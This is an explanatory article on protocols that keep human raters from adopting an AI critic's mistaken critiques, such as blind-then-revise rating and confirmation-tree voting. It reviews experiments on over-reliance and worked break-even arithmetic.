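# Protocols that keep human raters from following a mistaken AI critic

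## How a wrong critique changes a rater's verdict

Developers of AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge what the systems produce. A rater reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and scores it or marks it correct or incorrect. Developers use the ratings to measure a model or to train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, one model learns to predict the ratings and another learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Mistakes that raters make consistently can therefore end up in the trained model's behaviour.

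Raters miss many flaws, especially in long or technical outputs. One remedy is a critic, a model that examines the output and gives the rater a written critique of its flaws, with or without an overall verdict. Critics find flaws that raters overlook, but they also report flaws that do not exist, and some raters believe them. Researchers have proposed several procedures, or protocols, to keep the critic's help while stopping raters from following its mistakes. Raters can commit to a judgment before they see the critique, or rater and critic can vote separately. Other protocols require the critic to provide evidence or a reproducible failure, show the rater two opposed critiques, or disclose how often the critic errs.

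### One item and two routes of influence

In an invented example, a user asks for a Python function that returns the last *n* entries of a list. The model's answer is correct: it returns an empty list when *n* is zero and otherwise returns the usual slice, `items[-n:]`. The AI critic says the function returns the whole list when *n* is zero and recommends a score of 2 out of 7. That criticism would be right for the version many programmers write first, but this answer handles zero on the line before the slice. The rater has to score the answer after reading the critique.

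A critique that alleges a flaw the output does not have is a false alarm. A missed flaw is a real flaw that the critic passes over or praises. Both are wrong AI advice, where AI advice means any model judgment shown to the person making the decision, whether a verdict, a score, an answer or a critique. The term is broad because in many of the relevant experiments people saw only a score or prediction, without a critique. To call advice wrong, researchers need a reference label, which is the judgment they treat as correct when they score raters and critics.

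A rater over-relies when wrong advice leaves them doing worse than they would have done without it, and under-relies when they fail to use correct advice. A rater who agrees with a wrong critique has not necessarily over-relied, since they might have made the same mistake alone. Checking this requires a rating made without the advice, either by other raters or by the same rater beforehand. A rating that the rater records before seeing any AI advice on the item is called a blind rating.

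The critique of the list function can mislead a rater in two ways. The first is what psychologists call anchoring, where a judgment a person sees first pulls their own judgment toward it. The rater starts at the critique's verdict of 2, reads the code, thinks it looks better than that, and stops at 4. The second is that the critique draws attention away from other errors. Suppose the user had asked for the newest entries first and the function returns them oldest first. A rater may concentrate on the case *n* = 0, correctly reject the critique's claim about it, and still wrongly award 7 points because the critique kept them from checking the order.

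The two routes need different remedies. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever writes a critique of a scientific paper should not be the only one to turn that critique into a recommendation to accept or reject. Removing the recommendation removes the starting number, but the rater still reads a list of issues that someone else picked.

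The clearest evidence on attention comes from code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) injected 48 quality issues into twelve small programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and another third starting from a ChatGPT Plus review, which they could edit, cut or extend. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every injected issue and that the researchers falsely presented as automatically generated.

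Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept on average 89% of its issues. Their final reviews were longer than those of unaided reviewers and reported more issues (11.8 on average, against 7.7). But both groups caught a median of 50% of the injected issues, even though ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of them on average. The aided developers added very little of their own to ChatGPT's reviews, which missed flaws such as a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal. Two outside developers rated ChatGPT's additional issues as less severe than the injected ones, at 1.6 against 2.2 on a three-point scale.

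A review that began from ChatGPT's covered about as many lines of code as an unaided one, but together the aided reviews commented on 371 distinct lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews. Hiring several raters to catch each other's omissions is therefore less useful if they all read the same critique first.

A label alone can also shift a reviewer's attention unintentionally. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed code labelled as LLM-generated or human-written, with no critique attached. They fixated longer on the code with the LLM label, and even participants who reported no change of strategy tended to give it a brief extra check. People's own accounts of whether AI advice influenced them are therefore weak evidence.

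### When advice pays

Whether a critic helps overall depends on how often it is right and on what raters do in each case. Let *r* be the share of items on which the critic is right. Let *q1* be the rater's accuracy on those items and *q0* the rater's accuracy on the items where the critic is wrong, both with the critique in view. Then

accuracy = *r*·*q1* + (1 − *r*)·*q0*

Now compare this with the same rater working alone. Say the advice adds *g* percentage points of accuracy when it is right and costs *l* points when it is wrong. The net change is *r*·*g* − (1 − *r*)·*l*, which is positive only when

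*r* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

The right-hand side is the break-even share. With invented numbers, let *g* be 12 points and *l* be 18. The break-even share is 18/30, or 60%, and a critic that is right less often than that makes raters worse on average. If the unaided rater is 70% accurate on both kinds of item, then *q1* is 82% and *q0* is 52%, which gives the following (all figures invented):

| Critic is right on | Rater alone | Rater with critic | Critic alone |
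|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of items | 70% | 67% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| 90% | 70% | 79% | 90% |

In the 80% row, accuracy rises by six points, so on 1,000 items the rater makes 240 errors with the critic instead of 300 without it. But on the 200 items where the critic is wrong, the rater's errors rise from 60 to 96. The average hides this increase because the critic is usually right, and hides it better as the critic improves. Raters who read the same critic tend to make these 36 extra errors on the same items, so averaging over more raters does not remove them.

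The last column is a second check that is easy to skip when looking only at averages. Once this critic is right on more than about 74% of items, its own verdicts are more accurate than those of the rater who uses it. A rater may therefore do better with the critic than without it, but still do worse than the critic alone.

The formula can also be used to compare protocols. Suppose a protocol halves the loss from wrong advice, from 18 points to 9, and leaves the gain from correct advice at 12. The break-even share then falls to 43%. Now suppose a second protocol makes raters more suspicious of the critic in general, which is easy to do, and they become half as responsive to all its advice. The loss and the gain both halve, so the break-even share stays at 60%. With a critic that is right 80% of the time, the first protocol would raise the net benefit from 6 points to 7.8, and the second would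 cut it to 3.

Both *g* and *l* vary with the items and the raters, and probably with how persuasive the critic's prose is. An average effect of zero can also hide real effects on raters' judgments. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, not critiques, and found no average improvement. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, so they counted shared evidence twice.

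### What the first critique studies found

The early studies mostly tested whether critics help raters find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries, each of which answered a question about a longer text. Raters listed as many criticisms as they could and then scored the summary from 1 to 7. In the assisted condition they also saw up to eight critiques by the model, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each was, and could copy any of them into their list with a click. The model wrote a third of the summaries, people working honestly wrote another third, and people trying to mislead wrote the rest, giving each a flaw that was hard to detect.

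OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) got its best measurement from deliberately flawed summaries, because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Raters who saw AI critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters who did not. The paper cautions that the task was not hard, because people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

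Saunders and colleagues were concerned that raters who read many critiques would accept some invalid ones, so they asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge the raters' criticisms. The writers considered 71% valid when the raters had assistance, about the same as the 73% when they had none. With assistance, the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. If both sets of figures cover the same criticisms, the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

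That check offers only limited reassurance. Every summary in it had a real flaw by design, so it could not show how a false alarm affects the score of a sound answer. The critic did criticise sound answers, because the researchers forced it to write a critique even when nothing was wrong. On the model's own summaries, unassisted raters found something to criticise in 54% of cases and gave an average score of 5.6, while assisted raters found something in 78% and gave 4.9. Without a reference label, nobody can tell how much of that drop came from better judgment and how much from raters yielding to quibbles. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a misleading critique of a good output may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

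In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model, to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each bug as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs hard to find, they also tried to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Other critiques of the same code could then be compared on whether they caught the known bug, left out anything serious, or contained nitpicks or invented bugs.

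CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each item. It also invented bugs far more often than they did. To test the two together, the researchers gave contractors a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. These teams wrote critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's alone and much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. The teams' critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided contractors.

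McAleese and colleagues rightly count it as an advantage that contractors who saw the critic's comments made fewer false or trivial claims than the critic did alone. But these contractors also endorsed false or trivial claims that contractors working without the critic mostly did not make. How much this would harm an actual rating is unknown, because the contractors in this comparison were writing critiques, not scoring answers.

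In the same paper, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater scored "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of the gap surely reflects real flaws that the first rater missed, and part comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some of it may be over-reliance on the critic, but the study has no reference labels that would separate the three effects.

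The same work found a trade-off that anyone using a critic faces. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. The researchers built a search procedure to adjust this balance, and wrote that they did not know which balance would serve raters best. In the formula, that depends on *g* and *l*, which they had not measured.

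These critics are old, and newer ones are better, but false alarms persist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had models judge whether code meets its requirements without running any tests. Its subtitle includes the phrase "systematic overcorrection", and it examines biases that arise when the prompt asks for explanations and fixes, roughly as a critique prompt does. Human judges have also begun receiving AI critiques in large numbers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI conference AAAI-26 gave human reviewers AI reviews of the papers they were judging. Most survey respondents said the AI review had not changed their evaluation, and a minority said it had. There is some reason to doubt the majority's answer, given what the eye-tracking participants believed about themselves.

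### When the wrong score comes from an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers that, unlike the experiments above, tested whether people correct advice the researchers knew to be wrong. The advice was a grade with no critique. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, each marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was three points too harsh. For the others, one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was three points too lenient. The experiment also randomized whether teachers were told the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grade.

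The outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one:

| Suggested grade | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.38 points off | 1.58 points off |
| Three points too lenient | 1.93 points off | 1.81 points off |

Under both labels, the teachers left a larger error after lenient grades than after harsh ones. These average distances don't show whether they corrected the two equally often, because a few large corrections and many small ones can give the same average. The paper's statement that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" compares the AI label with the colleague label. The label made a reliable difference only for harsh grades, where the AI label added 0.30 points of error after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, or 22% of the error under the colleague label. For lenient grades, the difference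 was small and could easily be due to chance.

Overly harsh errors are the main worry with AI critics, because a critic's job is to find fault and a false alarm is a harsh error. If people are slower to overrule an AI that is too strict than a colleague who is too strict, raters will accept a false alarm more readily from an AI critic than from a person. This extrapolates from bare grades to written critiques, which also give the rater something to check. That might help the rater catch the mistake, or it might persuade them to accept it.

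No group of teachers graded without a suggestion, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label but can't show how much of the remaining error the suggested 5 caused. Some of that error may come from teachers who don't grade by counting correct answers. The explanation for the label's effect is also less certain than the effect itself. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief that the harsh AI was more able, but they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both scenarios. It is difficult to see how both can be right, and they call their evidence on mechanisms suggestive.

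An AI label also doesn't always produce deference. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated how logical various comments were, without being shown a suggested score. Some of the comments contained planted fallacies. A fallacy lowered a comment's rating by 1.47 points when the comment had no label, by 1.28 when it was labelled as AI-written, and by only 0.42 when it was labelled as human-written, so people were most lenient when they were told the source was human. The Greek result may hold only for advice about someone else's work, or only for strict advice.

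### Planting errors to measure over-reliance

The Greek experiment uses planted errors, which are wrong critiques or scores that researchers insert on purpose to test whether raters notice them. When raters work with a real critic, the effect of its mistakes is hard to separate from the difficulty of the items, because real critics probably err most on items that people also find hard. Planting errors lets researchers separate the two. They choose items with a defensible reference label and randomly assign raters to see each item with correct advice, wrong advice or no advice. The drop in accuracy from no advice to wrong advice is *l*, and the rise from no advice to correct advice is *g*. Only *r* then has to be measured with the real critic.

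The group without advice is the part experimenters most often leave out, and without it a study can compare labels or protocols but cannot establish over-reliance in the strict sense. Reporting only overall accuracy also hides how often people over-rely or under-rely on advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of people who checked AI-written plans and drafts for errors, reports separate rates for over-reliance and under-reliance alongside overall accuracy.

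Experimenters can produce wrong advice in several ways. Goulas and colleagues kept the advice fixed and changed the work it accompanied, so the harsh and lenient suggestions look identical. McAleese and colleagues inserted bugs into good code, which puts the flaw in the output rather than the advice. This tests for missed flaws but not for false alarms. Testing for false alarms requires a convincing but false criticism. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a method that would work, though its purpose was to learn which properties of a critique matter for correcting video captions. A language model takes a correct human critique and adds one type of error at a time, while keeping the original's tone and detail.

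Planted errors have to resemble the real critic's mistakes, or the measured *l* won't apply to that critic. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than the bugs that raters had found in ChatGPT's ordinary output. An experiment in which half of the critiques are wrong gives precise estimates quickly, but it may also put raters on their guard within the first dozen items. Raters are in a different frame of mind when the critic has been right forty times in a row, and testing them under those conditions takes many more items per planted error.

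## Recording the rater's own judgment before showing the critique

In blind-then-revise procedures, the rater judges an answer alone, commits to that judgment, and only then reads the critique, so the critique's score cannot be the rater's starting point. Forensic science has an older form of this rule, called linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015. A fingerprint examiner documents the mark from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, so the print can't influence which features the examiner finds in the mark.

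### The procedure and its variants

In the earlier example, a critic wrongly faults a correct Python function and recommends 2 points out of 7. Under a blind-then-revise procedure, the rater first reads the request and the code while the critique stays hidden. The rater records a score, say 6, and a reason, such as "returns an empty list at zero, and the slice is right otherwise". The interface locks both entries and then reveals the critique. The rater checks the critique's claim about zero against the code and either keeps the 6 or enters a new score with a reason for the change. The system logs both scores, the reasons and the critique.

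Without the written reason, a rater in a hurry could enter a 4 for every item and wait for the critique. The reason also gives the rater something specific to compare with the critique. In this example, it already answers the critic's only complaint.

The log also shows how far raters move after reading a critique. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, define as

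weight of advice = (final score − first score) / (advised score − first score)

A rater who goes from 6 to 5 after a critique that recommends 2 has moved one point of a possible four, so the advice has a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the rater ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward the advice on average, although 50% would generally be reasonable for well-intentioned, independent advice.

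Researchers need separate averages for false alarms and correct critiques, because a careful rater would give a false alarm a weight near 0 and a correct critique a weight near 1. Some raters would also lower their score from 6 to 5 just because they reread the code. To separate this effect from the critique's influence, researchers need a group that rates the code twice and never sees a critique.

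The first rating can be full, with a score and a reason for every criterion, or provisional, a quick verdict that the rater expects to revisit. A provisional rating saves time, but a rater who knows that help is coming has less reason to look carefully. Some interfaces skip the first rating and delay the critique, in the hope that the rater will form a view in the meantime. Others show the critique only when the rater presses a button. Neither approach records what the rater thought beforehand, and a rater who never presses the button misses the correct critiques as well as the wrong ones. In the most elaborate variant, a model questions the reasons that the rater has written down.

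### Lay people who judged first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these variants on 199 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. On a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

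In one condition, participants answered first and could update their answer after seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in a third they had to click to see it. The researchers call all three designs cognitive forcing functions, meaning interventions that interrupt quick, habitual judgment. For comparison, other conditions showed the advice immediately or gave none. The table shows how participants did at picking out the right ingredient:

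| | No advice | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, questions with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut participants' accuracy loss from wrong advice by about half, from 41 points when the advice appeared immediately to 22 points.

The forcing designs did not raise overall accuracy, however. A quarter of the questions had wrong advice, so accuracy on the other questions works out from the table to about 72% with immediate advice, 67% with forcing and 40% with no advice. In the earlier formula, forcing cut the loss *l* from 41 points to 22 and the gain *g* from about 32 to 27, which lowers the break-even share from 56% to 45%. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, the two changes almost cancelled out. If it had been right 90% of the time, the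 same figures imply that accuracy would have been about 3 points lower with forcing than with immediate advice. This is rough arithmetic on adjusted averages, and the small drop in *g* could be noise.

The experiment also doesn't show that deciding first works, because the figures pool the three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them. Making people answer first may have produced most of the benefit, or it may have helped no more than making them wait.

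They also report that participants gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This claim rests on correlations showing that the more participants trusted and liked an interface, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Average trust and preference were only slightly lower for the forcing designs than for immediate advice, and the differences could be due to chance. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex.

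The benefit may also depend on the rater. The researchers split participants by how much they enjoy mentally demanding activities. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% in the half that enjoys such activities more. The other half showed no reliable gain, though both halves improved by similar amounts at picking out the ingredient alone.

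Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, isolated the effect of judging a case before rather than after seeing an AI's verdict. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. The participants rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system also gave a verdict on each case, without reasons, and its verdict on the third case contradicted the witnesses. One group judged each case alone and then confirmed or modified the AI's verdict. The other group confirmed or modified the AI's verdict first and then gave their own judgment on a screen that no longer showed the verdict.

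In the case with the wrong verdict, 66% of the people who judged before seeing it were correct, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. Deciding first protected the initial judgment from this large anchoring effect, but the protection did not last. When the people who had judged first then saw the wrong verdict and had to confirm or modify it, only 43% were correct. In the other group, 34% were correct at the same step, and the difference could easily be chance.

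In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases, using only witness statements that clearly favoured one side. The AI verdict was wrong in three of the cases. When the testimony favoured the defendant, people who had not yet seen the wrong verdict rated guilt at 18 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 28 among those who had seen it. When the testimony was incriminating, the averages were 80 and 71. But once both groups could see the wrong verdicts, 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others got all three cases right.

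Few people fully adopted the AI's wrong verdict. In the first experiment, 10 of the 74 people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict did so, as did 15 of the 76 who saw it first. The scale had only three levels, so the others who answered wrongly, 32 in the first group and 35 in the second, must have chosen "medium", a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. A rater who lowers a score from 6 to 4 after a critic's false alarm is making the same kind of compromise, and a developer who counts only full agreement with the critic will miss that shift.

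Participants may have given up their first judgment so easily because the last step required them to confirm or modify the AI's verdict, without asking whether they wanted to keep their own. Raters might be less easily swayed if their locked score stood unless they changed it.

Researchers also cite Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) in support of deciding first. Participants estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial. According to Agudo and colleagues, people were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's estimate and then predicted again. They were less accurate when they saw the estimate first or not at all. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. They add that a similar earlier experiment by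 Fogliato detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance between the orders.

### Radiologists who kept their first answer

The same paper reports a test in which 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings, if any, each one showed. The AI advice was a confidence figure for every finding and a red flag wherever the figure reached 60%, with no written explanation. Eleven radiologists saw the advice together with the X-ray. The other eight made provisional diagnoses first, then saw the advice and could revise them. The reference label for each finding was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves.

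The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, on 89% of findings compared with 91%. The gap is small partly because most findings were plainly absent. When the AI flagged a finding, 65% of those who judged first reported it, compared with 71% of those who saw the flag from the start. The flag itself affected what radiologists reported. AI confidence levels of 58% and 62% mean almost the same thing, but only the higher one produces a flag. At the threshold between them, the share of findings that radiologists reported jumped by an estimated 24 points when the advice came immediately and 11 points when it came later. The order made little difference for critical findings, which need immediate care.

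Less agreement with the AI helped when it was wrong and hurt when it was right. For findings on which the researchers expected the least disagreement among radiologists, accuracy was as follows:

| | Advice with the X-ray | Advice after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first lowered accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 points when the AI was wrong. With effects of that size, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The differences are uncertain, since two of the figures behind them have standard errors of 2 and 4 points. Still, they show how a procedure can reduce over-reliance and lower overall accuracy at the same time.

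The eight radiologists who judged first made 10,560 provisional diagnoses and changed only 70 of them. Even where the AI disagreed with them, they changed only about 5%. They found the advice useful for 17% of the images, while the other group found it useful for 36%. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion from a colleague 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group, though these rates varied a great deal between individuals.

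Fogliato and colleagues had expected the extra step to slow the work substantially, but found no such effect. The median time per image was 139 seconds for those who judged first and 152 seconds for the others, and the averages were 191 and 189 seconds. With so few radiologists, some of whom worked several times faster than others, the experiment could have missed a slowdown of a minute per image. The radiologists who judged first did feel slower, giving an average rating of 2.5 on a seven-point scale when asked whether the AI had sped them up, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

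These radiologists could keep their own diagnosis by doing nothing, whereas Agudo's participants had to respond to the AI's verdict. That may be why the radiologists hardly changed their judgments and the lay participants changed theirs too much. The two groups also differed in expertise, task and kind of advice, so this explanation is a guess that an experiment would have to test.

### Raters who saw written rationales

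Raters in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) saw scores with a written rationale, which is closer to an AI critique than the predictions, verdicts or ingredient lists shown in the experiments above. EduPanel is an AI judge that scores teaching videos for a specified kind of learner. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored all 12 videos blind, from 1 to 5 on ten criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw EduPanel's score and rationale for each criterion, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

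The researchers planted errors by changing some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points. They kept only errors that a rater could verify from the video itself, which left 26. The raters knew that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

Dong and colleagues call a planted score that is too harsh a "false negative" and one that is too generous a "false positive". This reverses the usual convention for scoring critics, in which a false alarm is a false positive. Of the 26 planted errors, 17 were too harsh, making them the equivalent of false alarms, and 9 were too generous. The paper's "false-alarm rate" of 10% is how often the raters rejected a correct AI score.

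If an agreement mark of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 29% when the planted score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. They caught 40% of the errors that were too harsh and 51% of those that were too generous. This fits the Greek teachers' reluctance to overrule an AI that graded too strictly, but there were so few planted errors that the particular items could explain the difference. A randomly chosen rating of a planted error had a lower agreement mark than a randomly chosen rating of a correct score about 77% of the time.

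These catch rates may be too optimistic for ordinary work. More than a fifth of the scores were planted errors, and raters had instructions to verify the scores and not copy them. Dong and colleagues do not say whether they rewrote the rationales to match the planted scores. If a harsh score appeared beside a rationale that praised the video, raters could have spotted the error from the mismatch alone, whereas a real critic's false alarm comes with an argument supporting it.

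Raters revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that raters often recognise a bad score without changing their own. That is usually the right response to a planted error, since a rater whose blind score was sound should keep it. Revisions that moved towards the planted score and away from the reference label are more worrying. The paper reports these as 17% of revised ratings, which would be about 11 of the 312 ratings on planted errors, or about 53 if "revised ratings" means every second-round rating.

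The revisions on the 80 correct AI scores are also oddly concentrated. The raters made roughly 160 revisions, all on about 15 of those scores, so around nine in ten raters revised on those 15 and nobody revised on the other 65. Twelve raters working independently would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, and the revision rates deserve little weight until someone explains it.

When the AI's scores were unaltered, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw those scores. A single researcher set the reference labels with the AI's commentary available, which favours the AI. When the references were built only from the blind scores, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points. No control group rated the videos a second time without the AI, so some of the improvement may come from practice or a second look.

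The raters agreed more closely with one another in the second round, which Dong and colleagues treat as independent evidence that the AI helped. This is weak evidence, because twelve people who move towards the same scores will agree more whether those scores are right or wrong. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's scores from the start, so it can't show whether the blind round helped anyone catch the planted errors.

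### Does the first rating become an anchor?

The main objection to blind-then-revise procedures is that raters may anchor on their own first judgment instead of the critique. A rater who has given a score of 6 and written down why may defend it against a correct critique. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on why people find it hard to reverse a decision. People favour evidence for what they already believe, dislike writing off effort they have spent, and need more effort to reopen a finished analysis. This explanation fits the radiologists' behaviour well, since they dismissed nearly all of the AI's disagreements even though it was more accurate than they were.

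The experiments with laypeople don't fit it. Many of Agudo's participants abandoned correct first judgments. An experiment with pathologists also suggests that judging alone first offers limited protection. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts estimated again, this time while seeing the prediction of a real and fairly error-prone AI model. They made half of the estimates in each round under time pressure.

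In their second estimates, experts gave the AI's prediction almost as much weight as their own first estimate, and they gave it more weight under time pressure. In about 7% of assisted estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the right side of a clinically important threshold followed a wrong prediction to the other side. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

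After two weeks, few experts would remember their first estimates, so the experiment didn't test how they revise a locked score. The measured pull is also probably too high. The AI's prediction and a fresh estimate both track the true percentage, so the prediction would help forecast the second estimate even if the expert had never seen the prediction. The experiment had no group that estimated twice without the AI, so it can't show how much of the measured pull came from seeing the prediction.

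The objection describes a real risk, but writing down a score does not automatically create it. The risk seems most serious when raters are confident experts, when keeping the first score takes no action, and when the advice gives them nothing to check. A written critique may help by giving raters something specific to check. A radiologist who disagrees with a red flag can only look at the X-ray again, while a rater who reads that a function fails at zero can go to the line that handles zero. EduPanel is the only one of these experiments that gave raters a written critique, and its revision figures are too strange to show whether this helps.

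One response to the objection is to question the rater's reasons directly. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built a system that does this for predicting house prices. A participant predicts, for instance, that a house sold at a high price, names the features behind the prediction, such as living area and condition, and states a confidence of 76%. The system then calculates how probable a high price would be if the model knew only those features. Next it adds a feature that the participant left out and calculates the change:

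change = P(high price | named features + new feature) − P(high price | named features)

In the paper's example, the probability is 67% with the two named features, and adding the number of bedrooms raises it by 11 points. When the change is large enough, the system asks the participant how the extra feature would affect their own confidence, and reveals the model's figure only after they answer. It also tests the effect of removing a feature the participant named, and looks for the strongest case for a different answer. It never states the model's own prediction.

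In a controlled study, participants who used this system over-relied on AI less than those who had more conventional support, such as a prediction with an explanation. But they could also under-rely on it more, and they found the task more mentally demanding. The reduction in over-reliance came mostly from participants who knew the domain better, were very familiar with AI or had more education. Because the method may increase under-reliance, it doesn't resolve the worry that people ignore good advice once they have committed to a judgment.

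The method would also be hard to transfer to rating answers or code. A house has a fixed list of features, and a statistical model can assign a probability to any subset of them. A rater's reasons for scoring an essay are free text, so a language model would have to write the questions. Tian and colleagues criticise existing systems of that kind because their feedback is often broad and generic. A misguided question could also distract the rater from other errors, just as a misguided critique can.

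An easier response is to use the disagreement even when the rater doesn't revise. Dong and colleagues suggest treating a rater's disagreement with the AI as a signal for additional review, and Agudo and colleagues would give the final decision to a human auditor or committee. Both proposals depend on keeping the first rating. In Agudo's first experiment, the people who judged first were right more often before they saw the AI's wrong verdict than afterwards, so storing only the final answers would have discarded the more accurate set. A developer who has locked and logged the blind ratings can go back to them, or count them as votes that nobody revises.

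## Counting the rater and the critic as separate votes

If blind ratings count as votes, the first rater doesn't need to see the critique. The rater and the critic judge the item separately, and if they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second rater, who also hasn't seen the critic's view, decides. In *Confirmation trees*, Andersen, Analytis and colleagues (2023) proposed this kind of tie-break as a way to use AI judgments while a person still approves every decision. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call the design the hybrid confirmation tree.

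In the Python example, the critic votes "incorrect" because of its false claim about zero, and the first rater votes "correct". The second rater then judges the code without seeing the critique. The false alarm counts as one vote out of three, however persuasive it is.

### What a wrong vote costs

Let *h* be the share of items a rater judges correctly and *m* the share the critic judges correctly. Suppose that every verdict is either "correct" or "incorrect", that both raters are equally accurate, and that nobody's errors are related to anybody else's. The final verdict can be right in three ways, and their probabilities add up:

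accuracy = *h*·*m* + *h*·(1 − *m*)·*h* + (1 − *h*)·*m*·*h*

With invented values of 0.75 for the raters and 0.80 for the critic, this gives:

| First rater | Critic | Second rater | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not called | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.6000 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.1125 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.1500 |
| **Total** | | | **0.8625** |

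The tree is therefore right on 86.25% of items, more than either the rater or the critic alone. The first rater and the critic disagree on 35% of items, so each item takes 1.35 ratings on average. A majority vote of three such raters would be right on 84.4% of items and would take about 2.4 ratings per item, even if the third rater voted only when the first two disagreed.

The tree's accuracy again depends on whether the critic is right. When the critic is right, the tree is right 93.75% of the time (0.75 out of 0.80). When the critic is wrong, the tree is right only 56.25% of the time (0.1125 out of 0.20), well below a single rater's 75%. The raters didn't over-rely on the critic, because they never saw its advice. But the critic's wrong vote still lowers accuracy, because both raters now have to be right. If the first rater makes the same mistake as the critic, the item passes without going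 to a second rater.

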